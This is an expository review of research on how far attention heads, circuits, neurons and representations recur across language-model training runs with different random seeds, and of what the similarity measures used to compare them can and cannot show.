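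In every configuration, the residual stream was more similar between runs than the heads were. This is plausible because the stream adds up the heads' contributions. If one head does a job in one run and two heads share it in another, no head has an exact counterpart, but the two heads' combined output can equal the single head's. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the two similarity scores are not on the same scale. The researchers compared the streams with centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations, and the heads with the cosine of their attention weights.

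### Are the unstable heads the important ones?

Unstable heads would be a minor problem if models could do without them. To find out, Bali and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much perplexity rose:

ΔPPL(h) = PPL(without h) − PPL(intact model)

Within each layer, they then calculated the correlation between the heads' stability and this increase. A negative correlation means that removing the less stable heads does more damage. They report that the correlation tended to fall with depth, and conclude that in deeper layers unstable heads matter more than stable heads in the same layer.

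The evidence for this is weak. The researchers describe the correlations within layers as small and somewhat noisy. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.71 in a layer with eight heads, or ±0.58 in a layer with 12. A consistent trend could be real even if no single layer reaches that threshold, but eight or twelve noisy values are not firm evidence of it. The researchers also removed heads only from the anchor run, so we don't know whether the pattern would appear with another anchor.

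The abstract still made the same claim when the paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The plain-language summary published there fits the evidence better because it claims only that unstable heads are relatively more important in "some deeper layers".

### A head that moves between layers

The stability score compares attention in general and doesn't measure what any head contributes to language processing. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) began with one linguistic task, telling apart the meanings of ambiguous words such as "lamb", which refers to meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and to an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". They used 504 such pairs of sentences, for which people had rated how closely the two uses of the word were related. For each pair, they measured the distance between a model's two vectors for the ambiguous word. They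 then calculated R², the share of the variation in the human ratings that these distances explained. R² was 0.15 for the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million weights, and 0.52 for the one with 410 million.

Rivière and Trott looked for heads that direct attention from the ambiguous word to the clue, for example from "lamb" to "marinated". In the main run of the smallest model, head 2 in layer 3 placed 76% of its attention on the clue on average. Its attention to the clue and the model's R² both rose sharply early in training. Disabling the weights that direct attention in this head and in head 1 of the same layer lowered R² more than doing the same to two other heads in layer 3.

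They then repeated the search in nine more runs of this model, each from a different seed. In every run, R² jumped at about the same point in training, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A preference for normal word order, such as "wooden beam" over "beam wooden", also emerged in sudden steps at similar times across the runs. But the head with the strongest attention to the clue was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

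Rivière and Trott call this distribution bimodal and connect it with the split outcomes that Zhao and colleagues found, but that comparison goes too far. In the question-formation experiments, the two clusters of runs followed opposite rules. Layers 3 and 4 are adjacent in a six-layer model, so nine runs could just as well form a single cluster spanning both.

The main score used by Bali and colleagues compares heads only within the same layer, so a head that does the same job one layer later in another run would count as unstable. When they searched across all layers, the matches for middle-layer heads were dispersed, so shifts between layers may partly explain the low scores there.

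The moving head's function is less clear. In the original sentences, the clue always comes immediately before the ambiguous word. When the researchers changed a phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 attended mostly to "of", while head 1 still attended to "friendly". The head with the strongest attention seems to depend heavily on position, although it did attend to clues more than to preceding words in general. The researchers ran this check and the disabling experiment only on the main run, so in the other nine runs, the head that appears in layer 3 or layer 4 might mostly be attending to the previous word.

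Rivière and Trott say the nine runs were trained on an identical sequence of tokens, but in this collection each seed also reshuffles the training text. So the starting weights may not be the only reason the head's position differs between runs.

Single heads also appear to matter less in bigger models. The 410-million-weight model had several heads that attended to the clue even when its position or part of speech changed. Disabling six of them reduced R² far less than disabling the two heads in the small model, perhaps because other heads have overlapping functions. The larger model has 384 heads, compared with 24 in the small one, so the task could be divided among them in many more ways. The researchers did not test how this division varies between seeds at this size.

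### One procedure, different numbers of heads

The best-understood circuit in language models continues repeated phrases. If a text contains "the cat" and later another "the", "cat" is a good guess for the next word. A transformer can make this prediction in two steps. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information to each token's vector about the token before it, so the vector for "cat" records that it followed "the". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "the" uses this information to attend to "cat" and raises the probability that "cat" comes next.

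*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied this circuit in four runs of a small transformer with about 3 million weights, two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The runs differed in both their initial weights and the order of their data. The table lists the heads in each role, numbered from 0 to 7 within each layer. Current-token heads, which attend mainly to the token they are processing, also appear to be involved.

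| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

Seeds 1 and 4 each have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while seeds 2 and 3 have one of each. Renumbering the heads cannot remove this difference, though the exact counts depend on how strongly a head must show a behaviour to receive the label. All four runs have their induction heads in the second layer, but an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer and the model has only two layers, so this is not evidence that training favours the same layer across seeds.

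Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in a larger pattern, which they measured with susceptibilities. They made many small random changes to a head's weights, favouring changes that kept the model's average loss low. For a head *C* and a particular token, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L)

where φ_C is the change in average loss caused by altering only head *C*, ℓ is the loss on that token, and *L* is the average loss. If the changes that harm the model overall also make this token especially hard to predict, χ is negative and the head normally supports the token. A positive value means that the head normally works against it.

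Wang and colleagues described each token in its context with 16 numbers, one per head. They then used a program called UMAP to place 260,000 tokens on a three-dimensional map, with tokens close together if the heads treat them alike. The maps from the four seeds have very similar shapes, and beginnings of words, repeated phrases and long runs of spaces occupy similar regions in each. However, a group of spaces broke away from the rest during training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. The researchers conclude that what a particular head does depends on the run, while the overall organisation is to some degree universal.

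The maps are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look. In the run studied most closely, a single direction explains 95% of the variation between tokens, and it mainly reflects whether the heads as a whole support or oppose a token. Only the remaining 5% can show how work is divided among the heads, so two maps could look alike mostly because the same tokens receive broad support in both runs. The comparison between seeds was also largely visual, and UMAP can distort distances. The second most important direction, which explains 2.6% of the variation in the first run, provides more specific evidence. In all four seeds, the heads in the table stand out from the others in their own layer along this direction. The previous-token and current-token heads have the highest values in the first layer, and the induction heads have the highest in the second. The circuit therefore produces a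 similar pattern even when the number of heads differs.

### Circuits that persist during training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. People often cite their paper, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, as evidence that circuits are universal. In one of its four tasks, subject–verb agreement, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". In another, it should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

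At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much every connection between components affected performance on the task, then looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. To check a circuit, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the signals outside the circuit with those from an altered sentence, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

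Models of most sizes learned the tasks after training on similar amounts of text. Induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the second task, appeared after 2 to 8 billion. Individual heads could later lose a role and others take it over, but the overall procedure for choosing the name stayed the same.

These comparisons are mainly between checkpoints and between model sizes. Two checkpoints of one run share their starting weights and much of their training, so a circuit that persists from one to the next might never have formed with another seed. The comparison between sizes is more relevant because models of different sizes cannot have the same initial weights. When they develop the same types of head, this suggests that those types do not depend on one particular set of initial weights. But when their circuits differ, the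 cause could be either the size or the seed.

Tigges and colleagues also report that copy suppression heads improve Pythia's performance on the name task, whereas earlier work found that they hurt GPT-2's. These heads lower the probability of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In Pythia they suppress the wrong name, while in GPT-2 they suppress the correct one.

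Larger differences appear between families of models. Bhardia et al. (2026) compared models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights and found very consistent circuits within the Qwen family, where a few attention heads wrote the information needed for the task. In other families, that information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Families also differ in data and design, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed either.

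### How many neurons reappear

A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. If *h* is a token's vector in the residual stream, the layer's neurons have the activations

m = φ(Wh + b)

where *W* and *b* are learned weights and φ is a simple curved function applied to each number separately. Rotating the neurons, unlike rotating the residual stream, generally changes a model's output, because φ acts on them one at a time. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a particular neuron in one run has a counterpart in another, which Gurnee and colleagues did in 2024 for small GPT-2 models trained from different seeds.

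Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, examined how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. They ran about 10 million tokens through two models and calculated the correlation between the activations of every possible pair of neurons. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart. Most of the results compare different families, such as Pythia and OPT, but one experiment compares two seeds of the same Pythia model at five sizes:

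| Model size (weights) | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches at step 1,000 | Matches at the end | Share matched at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

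Larger models have more neurons that match across runs, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. At the end of training, the number of matches is roughly proportional to N^0.68, where *N* is the number of neurons. Doubling *N* multiplies the matches by about 1.6, so the matching fraction falls by about a fifth. Untrained networks have few matches and show no such trend, so the matching method alone does not create it.

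A smaller fraction of neurons correspond between runs in the larger Pythia models, but Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs of the larger models they compared ended up agreeing better about the next token. In the two largest models, many more neurons matched at step 1,000 than at the end of training, although the models kept improving. Agreement between predictions also peaked early, at about step 256.

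Dravid and colleagues attribute the shrinking share to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a mixture of features. A more useful feature gets a neuron almost to itself, and that neuron will look similar in every run. Less useful features share neurons, and each run may combine them differently.

Their mathematical model ranks the features by usefulness, so that the feature of rank *r* has a value w_r proportional to r^(−β), with β > 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The network has a limited budget for isolating features, which grows in proportion to its number of neurons, and it spends the budget so as to maximise

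Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

The logarithm means that making a clean neuron even cleaner brings less and less benefit. At the best allocation, spending slightly more on any isolated feature brings the same gain, so w_r / (1 + s_r) is equal for all of them. This gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to some rank r₀, and zero for the rest. Adding up these values shows that the total cost grows roughly as r₀^β. Since the budget is proportional to *N*, r₀ grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than *N*. An exponent of 0.68 corresponds to β ≈ 1.5. The good fit does not confirm the explanation, because some value of β can reproduce any exponent between 0 and 1.

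The model also predicts that matched neurons should become more selective as networks grow, while the others remain mixtures, which is easier to test. Dravid and colleagues measured how far each neuron's effect on the output is concentrated on a few tokens. In Pythia, this concentration rose with model size for the matched neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. One matched neuron in the 6.9-billion-weight model could pick out JavaScript from code in several languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. The matched neurons were those shared between Pythia and OPT, which are different model families. Neurons shared only between seeds of one model may be less selective, since those runs also share their design and training text.

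With two runs per size, the figures for seeds are only a first estimate. A neuron that has a match in one other run may have none in a third, so the share common to all ten Pythia runs is probably smaller. A run may also represent a feature without having a matching neuron for it. For example, one run might have a neuron that responds only to JavaScript, while another represents JavaScript through five neurons that each also respond to several other things. Matching neurons one to one would miss this, even if a simple combination of the five carried exactly the same information as the single neuron.

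## Whether whole representations match after alignment

Researchers can compare whole representations, meaning all the numbers a layer produces for a set of inputs, instead of matching neurons one to one. The comparison has to allow for harmless differences, such as a rotation of the residual stream, without hiding real ones.

### An example with three runs

Suppose that three runs represent each word with only two numbers:

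| Word | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| keys | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (2, −4) |
| cabinet | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 4) |
| cabinets | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−2, −4) |

A quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), changes every vector in run A into run B's vector for the same word. Yet the runs are uncorrelated when compared one coordinate at a time. Down the table, the first number is 2, 2, −2, −2 in run A and −1, 1, −1, 1 in run B, which gives a correlation of zero, and the second numbers also have a correlation of zero. This quarter turn only swaps the two numbers and reverses one sign, but reordering coordinates and reversing signs cannot undo most rotations in BERT's 768 dimensions.

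Whether runs A and C match depends on the measure. Both have the same information, with the noun in the first number and singular or plural in the second. However, the gap between singular and plural is four times as large in run C, so the closest word to "key" is "keys" in run A and "cabinet" in run C.

### What each measure ignores

In representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, researchers compute the distance between every pair of inputs within each run, then correlate the two runs' lists of distances. Rotation preserves distances, so runs A and B agree perfectly. For runs A and C, the squared correlation is only 0.03.

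Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares products of vectors instead. Let *X* and *Y* be the two runs' activations, with one row per input, after subtracting the mean of each column. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the product of every pair of input vectors, and

CKA(X, Y) = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√(Σ K_ij²) √(Σ L_ij²))

This measure also ignores rotations and overall scale. It gives 1 for runs A and B, and 0.47 for runs A and C. The directions in which the vectors vary most mostly determine the score, so two runs can score highly while differing in a direction along which the vectors vary little but which matters for grammar.

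Researchers can also fit the rotation itself and measure how well it predicts one run's vectors from the other's. The best rotation *R* minimises ‖XR − Y‖² and is exactly R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. No rotation turns run A into run C, but a general linear map does so exactly by multiplying the second number by four, so allowing more flexible maps can hide more differences between runs.

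Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers run the first network up to some layer, pass the result through a fitted map, and feed it into the later layers of the second network. If the second network still performs well, the mapped vectors contain the information its later layers use. But a flexible enough map might do part of the task itself, especially if researchers train it to improve the final answers.

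### Comparing runs by their distances

The best-known comparison of this kind used image networks. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues trained ten copies of each of two designs on CIFAR-10, changing only the initial weights. Accuracy varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points within a design. For each layer, they recorded the responses to 1,000 images and calculated the distance between every pair of responses, which gave 499,500 distances. They then correlated these distances between runs and squared the correlation to get the share of variance in common.

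The first layers were very similar, but the shared variance fell with depth, to 44% in one design and 71% in the other. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, it was 62% in one late layer and 84% in the layer before the output. In the CIFAR-10 networks, changing the initial weights reduced the shared variance about as much as training on entirely different photographs of the same categories.

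The networks differed mostly in how they represented individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the vectors in each of the ten categories and compared the distances between these averages, the shared variance in the final layer was 88%, against 44% for single images. Training requires a network to separate cats from dogs, but it only loosely constrains where each cat sits relative to other cats. The 44% also depends on the distance measure. It was calculated with a correlation-based distance, and Euclidean distance gave 74% for the same layer of the same networks.

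Abdullah and Klakow (2023), in *Analyzing the Representational Geometry of Acoustic Word Embeddings*, examined networks that turn a recording of a spoken word into 512 numbers. They trained two designs with four objectives and six sets of initial weights each, or 48 networks in all. Task scores were stable from run to run, but the average CKA between runs varied with the objective:

| Training | Recurrent networks | Convolutional networks |
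|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Reproduce the word's sound or its phonemes (three objectives) | above 0.87 | above 0.87 |
| Bring recordings of the same word together and push other words apart | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The objective in the last row produced the best scores at telling words apart and the least similar runs. This is probably because it specifies which recordings belong together but barely constrains how different words are arranged, much as the image task did not constrain the arrangement within categories.

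The untrained networks agreed most closely, so a high similarity score is not evidence that training led two runs to the same solution. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) gives a similar warning about a measure based on nearest neighbours, the inputs whose vectors lie closest to a given one. Two untrained copies of the same image network already had an average overlap of 0.83.

Yang, Yu and colleagues compared repeated training runs with one another and with brain scans in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (May 2026). They scanned 102 adults on the first day of learning a small artificial language. They also trained two-layer GPT-style models on the same language, ten to predict the next token and ten to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. They then mapped where in the brain the distances between responses matched those in the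 models.

| Model | Correlation between runs' distances, layers 1 / 2 | Correlation between runs' brain maps, layers 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
| Grammaticality judgement | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.11 / 0.13 |

Squaring the correlations between runs gives roughly 50% and 60% shared variance, in the same range as the deeper layers of the image networks. Changing the objective had a far larger effect than changing the seed, since models with different objectives correlated at only about 0.08.

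The grammaticality models resembled one another slightly more than the prediction models did, but their brain maps hardly agreed. If a model's match with the brain is weak, noise may determine most of the map. The match might also depend on the part of the geometry that varies between runs. A study that trained only one grammaticality model could therefore have published a brain map that would not replicate with another seed.

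### Mapping one BERT onto another

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, looked for a map between the 25 BERTs that Sellam and colleagues trained. They allowed curved maps as well as rotations, but required them to be invertible, so that no information could be lost. Each step of the map splits a vector into two parts, *u* and *v*, keeps *u*, and changes *v* to

v′ = v · exp(s(u)) + t(u)

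where *s* and *t* are small networks and the multiplication is number by number. Since *u* is still available, one can always recover v = (v′ − t(u)) · exp(−s(u)).

They then measured the squared error between the mapped vectors of one BERT and the actual vectors of another. The error was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, then rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. Fine-tuning raised the maximum to 0.12 but left the lower layers similar. The pattern resembles that of the image networks, although squared error also depends on how large the numbers in each layer are.

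That dependence is a bigger problem for their conclusion that attention weights are far more alike between runs than representations are. The errors for attention were only 0.0002 to 0.0004, but attention weights are small numbers, so even unrelated ones may differ only slightly. Bali and colleagues found that many heads in the middle layers of GPT-style models had no close counterpart in other runs.

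Ren and colleagues also stitched pairs of fine-tuned BERTs together by mapping the last layer's vector from one model and passing it to the other's classifier. The table shows the accuracies in per cent.

| Map | Inference (MNLI) | Sentiment | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random labels | 33.6 | 50.4 | 52.9 |
| Linear regression | 37.2 | 54.1 | 45.9 |
| Ordinary neural network | 29.6 | 64.3 | 53.6 |
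| Invertible network | 75.8 | 74.0 | 86.3 |

The ordinary network's output was closer to the target vectors than the invertible network's on all three tasks, but it was much less useful to the classifier. A small distance between vectors therefore does not reliably indicate that the next layer can use them.

The invertible map's success is a fairly modest result. By its last layer, a BERT fine-tuned for inference has almost finished computing its answer, so the map mainly has to match three groups of sentences to three other groups. The distance tests also used the average of each sentence's token vectors, which can hide a difference at one position, such as the verb.

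The failure of the linear maps is less certain than it looks. Linear regression minimises squared error, so no other linear map should beat it on the sentences used for fitting. But on MNLI, another linear method had about half the error of linear regression, which suggests that the researchers did not fit or score the linear methods comparably.

### Rotations between nine Pythia runs

McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that a rotation explains most of the difference between runs. The main experiment uses nine Pythia models, each with 70 million weights, and a sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions called features. Its encoder chooses a few features for each vector, and its decoder adds them up to reconstruct the vector. Researchers use sparse autoencoders hoping that each feature will have a single meaning.

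McCann trained an autoencoder on one run and applied it to the others. If *h* is an original vector, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average vector, the explained variance is

EV = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a negative score means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average vector. Without alignment, the mean score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third layer onwards. After McCann fitted one rotation for each pair of runs at each layer, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

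The rotations were about as large as random ones. For a rotation *R* in *d* dimensions and the identity *I*, which leaves everything in place,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

The trace tr(R), the sum of the diagonal entries, is close to zero for a random rotation, so with d = 512 the expected distance is √1024 = 32. McCann measured 31.99 on average. Two runs therefore appear to share no preferred coordinates, as expected from the angles of over 80° between the BERT runs' subspaces.

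The evidence does not establish McCann's conclusion that the runs compute the same function in different coordinates. In the same study, McCann tested an autoencoder for a toy transformer that processes brackets. When it was given random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, the explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98. High explained variance can therefore come from matching the overall spread of the vectors, even if individual tokens end up in the wrong places.

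Checking whether each feature responds to the same tokens in both runs is more informative. In the Pythia models, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's responses in the two runs from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the layer. Rotation reveals a good deal of common structure, but in most layers a large share of the features still respond differently. The Pythia runs also agree only moderately on multiple-choice questions, so they do not compute exactly the same function.

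Comparing the dictionaries without first rotating them gives a very different result. At least 99% of the features in the intermediate layers had a counterpart in another run's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5. This is puzzling if the runs differ by a random rotation, because two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The matches may arise because the autoencoders themselves started from similar random weights and retained traces of them.

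McCann's findings could help with steering, where researchers add a chosen direction to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Directions from one Pythia run did not transfer properly to the others without alignment. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's shorter account of the work, predicts that rotation will improve the transfer and that the rotations will work in models with more than 10 billion weights, but it lists both predictions as untested.

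### Features that change without a new language model

An autoencoder's random seed can affect which features it learns, even when the language model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same activations of the same model, changing only the autoencoders' initial weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

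EleutherAI reports an overlap of about 53% in another case. Smaller dictionaries overlapped more, and many of the features found with only one seed were still interpretable. One reason for the incomplete overlap is that a large dictionary can divide the same information in several ways, for example by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones.

These figures do not necessarily reflect differences between language models. If autoencoders trained on two Pythia runs shared 30% of their features, two autoencoders trained on the same run might share no more than that. Niu and colleagues found the same problem with the random seeds of probes used on BERT.

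Subspaces of a representation are more repeatable than the single directions that span them. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) describes a method that breaks a fixed language model's representations into directions. Across five runs on each of seven models, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.66 to 0.77, while the subspaces they span had a similarity of 0.81 to 0.89. All five runs began from the same starting directions, so unrelated ones might produce larger differences.

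Rotation cannot remove some differences between networks. In *Context Staircase* (2026), networks learned addition from ten seeds with the same data and settings. The similarities between the number tokens' vectors repeated at a frequency that varied from seed to seed. Rotation leaves these similarities unchanged, so it cannot turn one network's pattern into another's. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) also found very different internal solutions among thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision tasks.

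### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained with different objectives, on different data, and even on images instead of text are converging on a shared model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is about different models as they become more capable, not repeated runs of one model with different random seeds, but researchers study both with the same measures.

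The most direct evidence that one language model can use another's representation comes from Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*. Given "The capital of Germany is", a model normally answers "Berlin". They took the vector for "France" from a donor model, mapped it, and put it in place of the recipient's vector for "Germany". If the recipient then answered "Paris", the transfer had succeeded. Their map for a donor vector z_A was

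ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average vectors, *R* is a rotation and *s* is a single number that adjusts the scale.

Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion weights, the median success rate was 41%. The median was 55% when the recipient's own vector for "France" replaced the one for "Germany", while random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%. More flexible maps seldom helped. A general linear map fitted by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, did significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11. A rotation that used only 256 directions per model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy.

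This evidence is stronger than a similarity score because the recipient's later layers had to use the vector. All 20 pairs are of different models, but a rotation would probably work at least as well between two seeds of the same model. The test also covers only facts that both models already recall, and only the layers where the swap worked best on a separate set of facts.

Cheng and colleagues transferred whole vectors, and they needed a rotation because the individual numbers did not match. Dravid and colleagues could match only 5.3% of the neurons between two runs of the 410-million-weight Pythia. Both findings count against the claim Trask (2026) draws from Cheng and colleagues' result in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, that AI companies keep producing the same neurons.

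Whether alignment works depends on the layer and the input. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) reports that rotations brought the final-layer representations of five language models into a common space, where researchers could match a text's representation in one model to its representation in another with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93. The same method failed in the middle layers and on mathematical notation.

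Other researchers doubt that the usual scores demonstrate convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that similarity scores tend to rise when vectors have more dimensions, even if the models are unrelated. For two sets of independent random vectors with *d* dimensions and *n* inputs, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 768 dimensions, that is 0.88 for 100 inputs and 0.07 for 10,000. Many studies also compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

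To correct for this, they shuffle which input in one model goes with which input in the other, recompute the score many times, and find a threshold *c* that chance rarely exceeds. An observed score *s*, with a maximum of 1, then becomes

s_cal = max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c))

After this calibration, CKA largely stopped rising with model size, but the overlap between nearest neighbours still rose. The paper therefore proposes a narrower hypothesis, that larger models agree more about which inputs are close together but not about the overall geometry.

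Researchers now dispute the calibration itself. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that calibrating the best match over all layers can remove or reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers at a fixed depth, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction, so they consider convergence in overall geometry an open question.

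Repeated runs of one design have the same number of dimensions and layers, so neither number can create a false trend across pairs of runs, but both can still raise every score. A CKA of 0.8 between two seeds therefore means little without the score for shuffled inputs. An untrained pair provides another useful baseline.

### Matching geometry with different rules

A perfect match between representations does not guarantee the same behaviour. In the earlier two-clue model, both runs receive the same vector (x₁, x₂), so every similarity measure gives a perfect score. Yet the runs give answers of opposite sign when the clues conflict. Stitching would not reveal this difference on ordinary examples either, because run B can use run A's vector without losing accuracy.

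Two representations can also differ on the few inputs that matter and still score well on average. Suppose that, after rotation, two runs have identical vectors for 99% of sentences and unrelated vectors of the same typical size for the other 1%. On that 1%, the average squared error is twice the variance, so the explained variance over all sentences is 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.98. If the rare sentences are the only ones that separate a hierarchical rule from a linear one, this score does not show which rule each run follows.

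McCann's bracket networks show that networks with closely matching representations can have mechanisms that don't match equally well. The networks' outputs were nearly identical, and after rotation one network's autoencoder reconstructed the others' activations with an explained variance of at least 0.976. But when McCann removed ten components one at a time, the damage predicted from the first network correlated only 0.52 to 0.69 with the damage measured in the others.

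The results of Ahuja and colleagues suggest that runs following opposite rules in the question-formation task contain similar subnetworks. If so, the runs' representations might also be very similar, and comparing them on familiar sentences could easily miss the difference in rules. The questions the runs form from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" would reveal that difference.

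## What a finding about one trained model can support

Comparing rules or representations between runs takes several runs, and most researchers have only one finished model. Suppose they find a previous-token head in it, say head 4 in the first layer, and the model seems to use this head to continue repeated phrases. They might then claim that

- this model continues repeated phrases with the help of head 4;
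- this architecture and this kind of text tend to produce previous-token heads;
- any network that learns to continue repeated phrases must contain one.

### The evidence each claim needs

Researchers have to intervene on this model to support the claim about it. They can replace head 4's output with its average over many texts, then check whether the model still predicts "cat" after a second "the". If it no longer does, and removing other heads from the same layer harms the prediction much less, then the model relies on head 4, at least for texts like those tested. The head's attention pattern is not enough evidence, because later layers may not use what the head copies.

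Auditors of a deployed system often ask why that system, with the weights it has, refused a request or gave a biased answer. They can settle this by studying that one model carefully, without considering models trained from other seeds.

A claim about what an architecture and dataset produce needs evidence from more training runs, because it concerns the training procedure rather than any one trained model. All four small transformers that Wang, Baker and colleagues trained had at least one previous-token head, which is initial evidence for a claim of this kind.

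No number of training runs can establish that every network must contain such a head, because the next run might produce a network without one. That requires a proof, and the closest is in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024). The input in this task is *k* pairs, each a marker followed by a bit (0 or 1), with a question mark at the end. One of the markers is also a question mark, and the correct answer is the bit after it.

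In a one-layer transformer, the final token receives the bits only through each head's weighted average. However many bits there are, their contribution to one head amounts to a vector of *m* numbers and a total weight. It is also the same wherever the matching marker stands, so it must contain enough information to recover any of the *k* bits. With *h* heads and *p* binary digits of precision per number, this requires

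hmp ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

where n = 2k + 1 is the length of the input and *C* is a constant. A two-layer transformer needs a size that grows only with the logarithm of *n*, since its first layer can attach each marker to the bit that follows it.

The theorem is about depth, so it does not prove that a two-layer network must use a previous-token head. It also rules out little at ordinary input lengths. For one layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product hmp is 147,456, far more than the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can process at once.

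A single counterexample refutes a claim that every network must work in one way. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Researchers first found networks that place the numbers on a circle and add their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that a network can also learn modular addition without adding angles, by averaging the positions of the two numbers and working with the resulting point inside the circle.

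Some researchers try to separate the parts of a mechanism that the architecture determines from those that can vary with training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights use examples in the prompt to label sentences, for instance with "bar" for bad experiences and "foo" for good ones. In all three, attention heads in the middle layers add each example's class to the vector of its label. Later heads look up the labels whose class matches that of the new sentence.

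According to Gao and Gao, these later heads have to attend somewhere even when they have nothing to look up, because attention weights must sum to one. They attribute to training which heads do this, how many there are and which layers they are in. In Qwen3-4B, for example, they could identify two heads that work out the new sentence's class, while in the other two models many heads share this job. They studied one training run of each of three different designs, so the differences could come from the design, the data or the seed.

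Researchers studying one model could wrongly conclude that none of the heads they tested mattered if they removed only one at a time. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any single one of 288 heads changed the odds of the right label over the wrong one by a factor of at most about 1.13. Removing 24 selected heads together raised the odds by a factor of about 6.7, compared with 1.13 for 24 random heads.

### When two runs have the same mechanism

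Extending a claim from one trained model to its architecture and data requires a way to recognise the same mechanism in another run. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of the smallest Pythia model link adjectives to their nouns. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the paper would need to specify which other properties should recur in another run.

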